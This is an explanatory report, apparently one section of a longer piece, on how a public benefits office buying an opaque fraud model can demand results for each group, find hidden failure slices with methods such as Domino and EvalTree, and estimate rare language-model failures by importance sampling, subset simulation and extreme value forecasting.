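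Conversely, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing inequalities. It also warns that comparisons may be invalid when the selection of test cases is biased. It recommends stating how the data came about and adjusting for other differences between the groups. For the office, this means asking who was investigated and why, then checking a random sample of claims from each group with equal care.

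### What a buyer can require

European law will give buyers some of this information. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy, with its metrics, that the supplier tested under Article 15 and that users can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Suppliers must report performance for "specific persons or groups" only "when appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion over whether to include it.

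The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The earlier date would probably apply to a system that helps a public authority decide who keeps a benefit.

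The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed more detailed expectations for medical devices. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, refers to sensitivity, specificity, counts of each kind of error and subgroup analysis. The recommendations are non-binding and were still in draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026).

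A buyer who wants group results should therefore require them in the contract. The most useful format is a file with one row per test claim, showing the model's output, the answer in the key and the fields that define the groups. The office can then calculate each group's error rates itself. If the supplier will provide only a summary, it should give counts as well as percentages, report the two kinds of error separately and state how many groups it examined, including those it left out of the summary.

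The contract can also set a limit for each group it lists, though this won't protect groups it leaves out. The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval, because otherwise a supplier could pass by testing very few people. Suppose the office requires that the model wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of honest people in any listed group. If the supplier tests 40 honest claimants from a group and the model flags none, the upper end is about 7 percent on the one-sided calculation above, so the supplier hasn't met the requirement. If it tests 300 and the model wrongly flags seven, the 95 percent interval ends just below 5 percent, so the supplier has met it. This gives the supplier a reason to test enough people from each listed group, such as those who need an interpreter.

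## Finding groups of errors that nobody has labelled

A contract can hardly set a limit for a group if no record shows who belongs to it. Suppose the office's software reads each claimant's rent from a scanned letter and often misreads handwriting. The fraud model then receives a rent that doesn't fit the rest of the claim, and flags the claim. The database doesn't record whether a landlord writes by hand, so the office could compare all the groups it does record and never see the pattern.

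Medical models have the same problem. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the label "lung cancer", which covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the centre of the lung and some near its edge. These look different on a scan, but a developer who trains and tests a model on the single label gets a single score, which can stay high while the model misses most tumours of a rarer kind. The researchers call this hidden stratification. They worry about it because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the kind the model misses may well be the dangerous one.

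### Relabelling, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect in three ways, and found that performance could differ by up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets.

The most thorough way to find these groups, called schema completion, is to list the subtypes in advance and have an expert label every test case. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures, of which a model had caught 98.1 percent. The model caught only 91.1 percent of the cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0 percent of the subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13 percent of the cases but about 7 of the 12 misses. The method is slow and can't reveal a subtype that the expert left off the list.

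In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. A radiologist who did this for a chest X-ray model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model seems to have learned to rely on the tube, a shortcut like the surgical ink in the skin cancer images.

The researchers then measured this with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure was still 0.87, because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

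An audit depends on an expert noticing the pattern, so the researchers also tried sorting the cases by computer. They applied k-means clustering, which divides cases into *k* groups of similar ones, to the numbers the model computes just before its final output. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17 percent of those in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84 percent in a cluster with few. Someone comparing the two clusters would have a good chance of noticing the drains. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The AUC was 0.98 for patients with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but neither feature was much more common in one cluster than in the other.

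### What counts as finding a slice

Researchers call this kind of automatic search slice discovery, a slice being a set of cases that share a recognisable feature. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task precisely. The search starts with a trained model and a set of cases with known answers. The model underperforms on a slice *S* if

accuracy on cases in *S* < accuracy on cases outside *S* − ε

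where ε is the smallest gap worth finding. (They used 10 percentage points for the models they trained.) The search returns several rules, each of which assigns a case either to a group or not. It succeeds if, for every slice on which the model underperforms, at least one rule satisfies

P(case belongs to *S* | rule selects the case) > β

The definition requires a large enough share of the cases the rule selects to belong to the slice, and β sets how large. But it doesn't require the rule to select much of the slice. If 100 of the test claims have handwritten letters, a rule that selects only ten of them and nothing else fully meets the definition, even if the model's error rate on those ten differs from its rate on the other 90.

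For data in a table, a search can go through the columns. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite earlier methods that test conditions such as "nationality = Peruvian". If the office combined three yes-or-no answers instead of two, it would have 79,040 groups to check instead of 3,120, and correspondingly more false alarms. But every group comes with an exact description, and a computer can check them all quickly, so the office should try this method first. It can't find the handwritten letters, though, because no combination of columns describes them. The method has the same limitation with photographs, sound recordings and free text.

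### How Domino works

Domino is a method for such data. It first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases have similar lists. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a picture of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road".

The second step is to sort the cases into groups with a mixture model. This assumes that every case comes from one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own size, its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of correct answers and its own mix of model outputs. An algorithm adjusts all of these to make the following sum over the cases as large as possible:

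Σ log Σⱼ P(group *j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(correct answer | *j*)^γ × P(model's output | *j*)^γ

The inner sum runs over the groups. The number γ controls how much the answers and outputs count compared with what the case looks like.

Suppose the model flags an honest claim that could belong to either of two equally large groups, A and B. Its letter looks twice as typical of A as of B. Both groups consist almost entirely of honest claims, but the model flags 2 percent of A and 50 percent of B. With γ = 0, only the letter's appearance matters, and the odds are 2:1 in favour of A. With γ = 1, they become 2 × 0.02 to 0.50, or about 12:1 in favour of B. The claim therefore joins B, which contains most of the false positives, even though its letter looks more typical of A. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed the method this way so that errors of one type would end up together.

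In the last step, Domino describes each group. It averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding for their most common class, leaving what is distinctive about the group. It then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 problems with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually goes with the right answer (like the chest drains), and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36 percent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In a little over a third of the photograph problems, the phrase it ranked first to describe the slice was the slice's name or a synonym.

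That was a real advance, but Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the slices, so a buyer who runs it and finds nothing has learned fairly little. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. Still, Domino needs only the inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs, so the office could run it on an opaque model without the supplier's help.

### Later methods

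Domino leaves it to the mixture model to produce groups whose members belong together. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure this directly. They link each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and call a group compact if its members have many links to each other. Their algorithm gives each case *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

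Σ *wᵢ* × lossᵢ + λ × Σ *wᵢ* × *wⱼ* × linkᵢⱼ

where the loss measures how wrong the model was, the link is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the weights can't add up to more than a chosen share of the data. The first part favours errors and the second favours cases that resemble each other. On Domino's test problems, between 47 and 61 percent of the ten cases this method ranked highest belonged to the real slice, depending on the type of slice. The figures for Domino were 36 to 53 percent.

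Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that Domino's descriptions come from an outside model, so they may have nothing to do with why the model under study went wrong. CB-SLICE avoids this by working only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. The method changes one predicted feature at a time to find those that most affect the diagnosis, clusters the errors by these features, and describes each cluster by the features that most determine which errors are in it. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers known failures better than earlier methods. But a buyer can use CB-SLICE only if the supplier built a concept bottleneck model. It also clusters only errors, so the clusters alone can't show how often the model is right about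 similar cases.

Sometimes the office knows which feature it wants to check but has no record of it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for medical images that lack details such as the patient's age and sex or the quality of the picture. CAPRA predicts these details from the image, then uses a small set of images with known details to correct the predicted probabilities. The researchers also used the inferred groups to try to train models that do better on their weakest group, with mixed results. One training method's accuracy for its worst group rose from 66.9 to 79.0 percent on photographs of the eye, while another's fell from 77.7 to 74.5 percent on chest X-rays. A benefits office could similarly estimate from people's letters who needs an interpreter, but CAPRA covers only features that somebody has named in advance.

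Embeddings can also hide the cause of an error. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that seem irrelevant, such as how a technician set up the X-ray machine, but those differences may cause the model's errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore ignored the content of the images and clustered X-rays by how much of each consisted of coarse shapes and how much of fine detail. The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and the same share of sick patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. X-rays with very unusual profiles often had a much lower AUC, though in a few datasets it was higher.

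Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by anything visible in the images or by who the patients were. Without a description of such a group in words, nobody can tell a doctor which patients to watch. But a computer can calculate a new image's profile before the model processes it. An office that depends on scanned letters might use a similar method to send faint or blurred scans to a caseworker.

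### When the description covers more than the errors

With most of these methods, a person still has to decide what the members of a group have in common, and whether the model does badly on all such cases. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained a model to spot objects in photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

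The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 of these sets of 20 photographs and wrote down, for each set, what kind of photograph the model did badly on. The researchers then searched for photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

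| | Correct descriptions | Photographs in the set that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only Domino's lead over the random failures was statistically significant. So Domino seems to help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong.

In this study, descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for all the discovered slices. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

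Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms search for sets with many errors. An algorithm can pick out the failures within a group and leave out similar cases that the model got right, even though the group's description covers both.

Suppose the benefits office runs Domino and gets a cluster of 25 claims, of which the model got 20 wrong. A caseworker reads the files and correctly notes that 22 of the claimants live in shared housing, but wrongly concludes that the model can't handle shared housing. Of the 10,000 test claimants, 600 live in shared housing, and the model got only 24 of their claims wrong, or 4 percent.

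If the office sent all claims from people in shared housing to caseworkers, more of them would be decided wrongly. These people file about 12,000 claims a year, and the model would get about 480 of them wrong. Caseworkers get 5 percent of claims wrong, so they would make about 600 wrong decisions, and the office would have a great deal of extra work.

In this example, the office could find the mistake from its own database if that has a field for shared housing. The database has no field for handwritten letters, so somebody would have to go back to the scans.

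### Testing a discovered group on fresh claims

Even a count of all the matching claims will exaggerate the error rate if the office uses the same claims that led it to the group. Suppose the model makes errors at random on 3 percent of claims, and a computer divides the 10,000 test claims into 200 clusters of 50 without regard to the errors. A cluster will contain 1.5 errors on average, but some will have more by chance. The worst of the 200 will typically have five or six, an apparent error rate of 10 to 12 percent. The model's error rate on new claims of the same kind will still be 3 percent.

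Real slice discovery exaggerates more than this, because most methods use the errors to form the clusters as well as to choose among them. The remedy is to find the clusters and evaluate them on separate data, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did when they fitted Domino to one set of cases and measured its success on another.

The office first writes the description down as a rule, such as "the rent letter is handwritten", that someone can apply without knowing the model's output. Staff then pick out the new claims that fit the rule, investigate them to establish the right answer, and only afterwards look at the model's output. If they looked at the output first, they might be more likely to notice handwriting on the claims the model got wrong.

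Fifty matching claims are enough to confirm a serious problem. If the true error rate for handwritten letters is the usual 3 percent, the chance of five or more errors in 50 is only 1.7 percent, so the office can treat five errors as evidence of a higher rate. It is almost certain to see at least five if the true rate is 30 percent, but it will see that many only 57 percent of the time if the true rate is 10 percent. With 200 matching claims and a threshold of 11 errors, it would detect a rate of 10 percent about 99 percent of the time. An office checking ten discovered groups needs a stricter threshold, as it does with groups known in advance. For samples of 50, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from five errors to six.

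Finding the matching claims may be the hardest part. If 1 in 100 letters is handwritten, staff must look at about 5,000 claims to find 50. Investigating those 50 at half a day each would then take one person 25 working days.

When the data is text, a language model can help sort it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, looked at the 20 most popular text projects on a website for sharing model evaluations. Developers had divided their data almost entirely by existing labels or by simple properties such as length, because those are easy to compute. Searching for particular words is not much better, since a search for "muslim" or "islam" misses an online comment that refers to Muslims by mentioning Saudi Arabia. Yang and colleagues built a tool that turns a description into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text.

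When the group is rare, such answers need checking for the same reason that an AI grader's do. If the group makes up 1 percent of 5,000 claims, a language model that selects 90 percent of it but also selects 2 percent of the other claims will return 45 that belong and 99 that don't. An error rate of 30 percent in the real group would then appear as 11 percent among the selected claims. But a person can check 144 claims and remove those that don't belong far more quickly than they could check all 5,000.

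Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to medical images, forming 15 groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. A model for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was right about 90 percent of the time in most groups but less than 60 percent in some. Breaking the results down by the 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group that weak. This is good evidence that slice discovery can find real failures that a comparison of known groups misses.

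A second result is harder to interpret. In a test on skin lesions, they found a group of 738, only 17 of them malignant, in which the model was right just 5 percent of the time. The model must have raised false alarms about at least 680 harmless lesions. But their method uses the model's outputs to form the groups, so this group may be little more than the lesions that the model flagged. When cancer is rare, most flagged lesions are harmless, so such a group would have low accuracy whatever its lesions looked like.

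The benefits office's flagged claims are a group like that. Their error rate of 63 percent would hold in any new sample, but it only restates the model's precision. A useful description therefore has to be based on what the office knows about a claim before the model classifies it.

### Catalogues of language-model errors

Language models answer such varied questions that it is hard even to say what the groups might be. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups the questions in a benchmark by the skill they require. A language model writes a short description of the skill behind each question. An algorithm clusters these descriptions and keeps dividing the clusters until every question has its own place in a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down. A language model names each branch.

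EvalTree then goes down the tree and tests whether the evaluated model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches also fall below the threshold. So if a model is poor at algebra only because it is poor at abstract algebra, EvalTree should report the narrower weakness. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1 percent of questions on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1 percent of those on using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

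This avoids one of the problems with Domino, because the tree depends only on the questions and not on which ones the model got wrong. EvalTree can still pick out branches where the model was merely unlucky, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests but leave the user to choose a stricter threshold. However, when they compared EvalTree with other methods, they checked the reported weaknesses on separate questions, and EvalTree's were more accurate. They also created new training problems for the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and these improved a model's maths 2.5 times as much as general maths problems did.

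In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead group wrong answers by what went wrong. For each failure, a language model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps that a correct solution needs, finds the first serious mistake and gives it a short label. It then sorts the labels into categories, revising the categories as it processes more labels.

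The researchers applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and ended up with 17 categories. Logical mistakes were the most common. Next were answers that left out something the question had asked for, a problem they say has received little research attention. Misreading the task also ranked high, ahead of formatting mistakes and made-up facts.

A catalogue like this helps a developer decide what to fix. It is less useful to someone deciding which answers to check, because it describes the mistake but not what triggers it. The language model's rounding of 737 buses up to 738 would presumably go under "computation error", along with every other slip in arithmetic, but a user needed to know that the model made this mistake when the answer was a prime number. And since the catalogue includes only failures, it gives each category's share of the errors but not how often the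 model fails on any kind of question.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Architecture of Errors* that the number of categories also depends on how finely someone divides the errors. They assume that this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures examined, in which case finding five more categories could take about 15 times as many failures. That figure is very rough because they calibrated it on just a few published catalogues, but rare kinds of error plausibly take much more work to find than common ones.

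The office's list of 300 errors has the same limitation. A kind of claim that accounts for 1 percent of the model's errors would lead to about 60 wrong decisions a year. It would appear about three times in the list, which is too few for an algorithm to cluster and probably too few for a caseworker to notice.

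## Estimating rare failures by testing where they are likely

An error that rarely appears in a random sample may still be common in one kind of claim, and the office can test more claims of that kind. Suppose the software that reads rents from scanned letters sometimes misses the decimal point, turning $650.00 into $65,000. This happens on 0.1 percent of claims, or 200 a year. Only 1 percent of the letters are handwritten, but they account for 82 percent of the failures. The software therefore fails on 8.2 percent of handwritten letters (164 of 2,000 a year) and 0.018 percent of typed ones (36 of 198,000).

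The office doesn't know these figures, though it suspects that handwriting makes the failure more likely. A clerk can compare a letter with the recorded rent in half a minute, so 10,000 checks take about two working weeks. If the clerk picks the letters at random, about ten will show the failure. That result is compatible with between about 100 and 370 failures a year.

### Weighting the results back to true frequencies

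Importance sampling means testing likely failures more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results to undo the distortion. Let *P(x)* be the share of real claims that are of kind *x*, *Q(x)* their share of the test, and *f(x)* a score of 1 if the system fails on such a claim and 0 if it doesn't. The true failure rate is:

Σ *P(x)* × *f(x)* = Σ *Q(x)* × [*P(x)* ÷ *Q(x)*] × *f(x)*

Multiplying and dividing by *Q(x)* leaves the value unchanged but makes the right-hand side an average over the test instead of over real use. The tester can draw cases according to *Q*, count each failure as *P(x)* ÷ *Q(x)* failures, and divide the total by the number of tests. On average, this gives the true rate as long as *Q(x)* is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

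Suppose handwritten letters make up 17 percent of the clerk's test instead of 1 percent. Each failure on a handwritten letter then counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.059. Typed letters make up 83 percent of the test instead of 99 percent, so each failure on a typed letter counts as 0.99 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.19. If the clerk finds 140 failures on handwritten letters and two on typed ones, the estimated rate is (140 × 0.059 + 2 × 1.19) ÷ 10,000, or 0.106 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1.42 percent, about 14 times the true rate.

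The 17 percent isn't arbitrary. The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from the truth. If the clerk checks *n*₁ handwritten and *n*₂ typed letters, it is:

0.01² × 0.082 × 0.918 ÷ *n*₁ + 0.99² × 0.00018 × 0.99982 ÷ *n*₂

With 10,000 checks in total, the variance is smallest when each group's number of checks is proportional to its share of claims times √[failure rate × (1 − failure rate)]. The clerk would then check about 1,705 handwritten letters and 8,295 typed ones. This makes the variance about 3.9 times smaller than with random sampling, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 39,000 random checks.

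A gain of 3.9 may seem small when 1 percent of the letters hold 82 percent of the failures. The trouble is the other 18 percent. The clerk will find about 140 failures on handwritten letters but only one or two on typed ones, and each of those moves the estimate as much as 20 handwritten failures. Typed letters contribute 83 percent of the remaining variance. Even if somebody told the office the exact failure rate for handwriting and it spent all 10,000 checks on typed letters, the gain would be only 5.6. The result depends heavily on how many failures lie outside the region the office knows about:

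| Share of failures in the known 1 percent of claims | Reduction in variance with the best split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 82% | 3.9 times |
| 98% | 18 times |
| 100% | 111 times |

The best split also depends on failure rates that the office has yet to measure, so it has to guess them or run a small trial first. A moderately wrong guess does little harm, since an even split would still reduce the variance by a factor of 2.7. But if the office used 90 percent of its checks on handwritten letters, the variance would be 1.8 times as large as with random sampling. The weights can be wrong too. If handwritten letters are really 1.5 percent of claims but the office uses 1 percent, it will underestimate their contribution by a third.

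### Evidence that failures concentrate

The best evidence on how realistic it is for a few inputs to cause most of the failures comes from arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned nine problems from GSM8K, the collection of grade-school maths problems mentioned earlier, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula supplied every right answer. They tested three fairly small language models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

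Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, the researchers used majority voting. The model answered each problem 4 to 24 times, and they counted only its most common answer. This removes most one-off errors and leaves the problems that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

In the highlighted cases, one value in one blank accounted for 81 to 86 percent of a model's failures. In one template, the problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, with 31 possible fractions. About 82 percent of gpt-oss's failures came when the fraction was 2/7. It would correctly work out that there were 84 golf balls, then give two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sweetening coffee, 86 percent of Qwen's failures came when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. Qwen then tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons without being asked to. In a problem about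 a field, 81 percent of Gemini's failures came when the area was 35 hectares or square yards.

Not all of the results are as striking as these examples. For each blank, the researchers calculated what share of the failures would have to move to another value for all values to fail equally often. For each problem's most uneven blank, this share ranged from 98 percent for Gemini on the field problem to 21 percent for the same model on a problem about popcorn. Failures were most concentrated where they were rarest, and more votes usually increased the concentration, presumably because voting removes random slips, which can happen on any problem.

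The fraud model makes no random errors of this kind, which is mildly encouraging for the office, but real claims don't have clearly labelled blanks.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts through a Qwen model five times each. The model gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 of them, but it gave an unsafe answer to 790 of these in a separate set of 150 runs. The researchers used only the five-run results to train a second model to rank the 4,923 prompts by risk. The tenth ranked riskiest contained 25.4 percent of the 790, about two and a half times what chance would give. For a Gemma model, the figure was 18.7 percent.

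It is useful to know where a quarter of the failures are likely to be, but that is far below 82 percent. Some of the 790 may also not be real failures. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample of answers, and one wrong verdict in 150 runs is enough to put a prompt on the list.

### Learning where to test

A tester who doesn't know about 2/7 in advance has to discover it. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which starts with random tests and gradually shifts them towards whatever has failed so far:

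1. Start with a sampling distribution *Q* that gives every value in every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems from *Q*, run the model and keep the problems it gets wrong. If there are none, leave *Q* unchanged and draw another batch.
3. Weight each failure by *P* ÷ *Q*, so that a value doesn't look worse merely because the tester has started to draw it more often. For each blank, work out what share of the weighted failures had each value.
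4. Form the new *Q* from 10 percent of those shares and 90 percent of the old *Q*.
5. After ten rounds, mix in some of the original distribution (10, 30 or 50 percent). This is called defensive sampling.
6. Estimate the failure rate from the results by importance sampling.

The fraction 2/7 initially appears in about 3 percent of the juggling problems. If 82 percent of the weighted failures contain it in every round, its share of the tests rises to 11 percent after one round and 55 percent after ten. Mixing in 10 percent of the original distribution lowers the 55 percent share to 49 percent. Each failure with 2/7 then counts as about a fifteenth of a failure.

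The method adjusts each blank separately, which wastes some tests. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also often test 35 × 17 and 20 × 43.

Kim and colleagues compared how many runs their method and random sampling needed to produce an equally narrow 99 percent interval. At best, their method needed 156 times fewer runs, for Gemini on the field problem with 16 votes. With 8 votes and the same settings, the reduction on that problem was less than threefold, and with 4 votes there was almost none. No other combination of model and problem gave more than about a 17-fold reduction, and a few gave none. The researchers picked the most efficient batch and sample sizes after the fact, using a reference value for the true rate. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't do that, so these reductions are probably somewhat optimistic.

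The estimates are precise enough to separate models that look the same on an ordinary test. One template asks what percentage of a fish's length its attached remoras add up to. With 16 votes, gpt-oss failed on 0.025 percent of versions and Qwen on 0.061 percent, with margins of about 0.002 percentage points. Both are more than 99.9 percent accurate, but in a million such problems Qwen would make about 610 mistakes and gpt-oss about 250. Still, gpt-oss isn't more reliable in general, since on a problem about placing eggs on trays it failed 0.16 percent of the time, while Qwen with the same number of votes didn't fail.

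Small differences between high accuracies matter because the number of failures can multiply while accuracy barely changes. A system that is 99.9 percent accurate makes 1,000 errors in a million cases, and one that is 99.999 percent accurate makes 10. This is a hundredfold difference. Kim and colleagues, who use the same failure counts as their example, mistakenly call it an order of magnitude, which would be tenfold.

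### Reaching a rare failure in stages

The cross-entropy method needs at least a few failures to learn from. Subset simulation can start without any, as long as the tester can measure how close each case comes to failing. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(mild) × P(moderate, given mild) × P(severe, given moderate)

If each of three factors is one in ten, their product is one in 1,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

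Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a tool called RARETRAP on this principle. One of the failures they study is a model that doesn't stop writing. They measure its severity by response length in tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes, and count a response of 20,000 tokens or more as a failure.

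To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting produces a response of at least 20,000 tokens, the researchers started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. The researchers took the 100 prompts behind those responses and made repeated small changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts whose responses met that threshold. The longest tenth of these responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and repeating the procedure from there raised the threshold to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long.

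In the last set, nearly all of the longest GPT-5.4 runs were failures in which the model used up its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

This probability depends on the distribution the random prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate each prompt by drawing random numbers and converting them into the nearest tokens in a small language model's vocabulary, which gives a string of 40 tokens that need not be grammatical or meaningful. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 percent of these prompts. The researchers warn that their probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". For example, the Phi-4-reasoning model reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 random prompts, but this does not mean that it never finishes an answer for an ordinary user.

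The choice of random prompts can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model. Nemotron Nano, a 9-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, had a failure rate of 54.5 percent on prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93 percent on prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. RARETRAP can compare several models on one set of prompts, but it can't predict how many failures a buyer will see next year. In four comparisons with random sampling on the same prompts, its average estimates fell within the expected range. The researchers claim accuracy only for probabilities as large as those they checked this way.

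The benefits office could try something similar with the fraud score, which shows how close an honest claimant comes to being flagged. It would need to vary the claims while keeping each kind of claim as common as it is in real life, because otherwise it could get a precise probability for claims that nobody files.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach is to measure the nearest misses in a small test and use them to estimate how much worse the worst case would be in a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

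They start from the fact that a prompt which looks harmless after one run may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance *p* the prompt's elicitation probability and convert it into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts that score above *ψ* obeys a simple rule once *ψ* is high enough:

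log(share of prompts above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for *ψ*, and convert *ψ* back to *p*.

In practice, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third again gives 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should produce the harmful answer about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent of the time.

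Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, up to 900 times as many. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings for this task, 72 percent were. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

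A supplier can use forecasts like these as a warning that failures will soon follow a clean test, but they are too rough for a contract. They also depend on later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Even when the source stays the same, there is reason for caution, because in Schwarzer and Niekum's results with toxic prompts, a forecast from near misses was too low for all eleven models.

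In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, but in a much more artificial setting. They fed random strings of tokens from eight known distributions to language models with one, two or four layers, and studied how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs each and found that they lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these rates using only 65,536 runs.

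They compared two approaches. Importance sampling uses the model's gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the output, to guide the search for inputs that produce the token. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. The better version of this extrapolation splits the internal state from each run into two components and combines every first component with every second. That turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion hypothetical ones, but it works properly only if the components are independent.

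Importance sampling was more accurate. Jones and colleagues can handle whole answers and a wider range of harmful behaviour, but they forecast over fewer powers of ten. Wu and Hilton need access to the model's internals and an exact description of the inputs, which an office buying an opaque model won't have.

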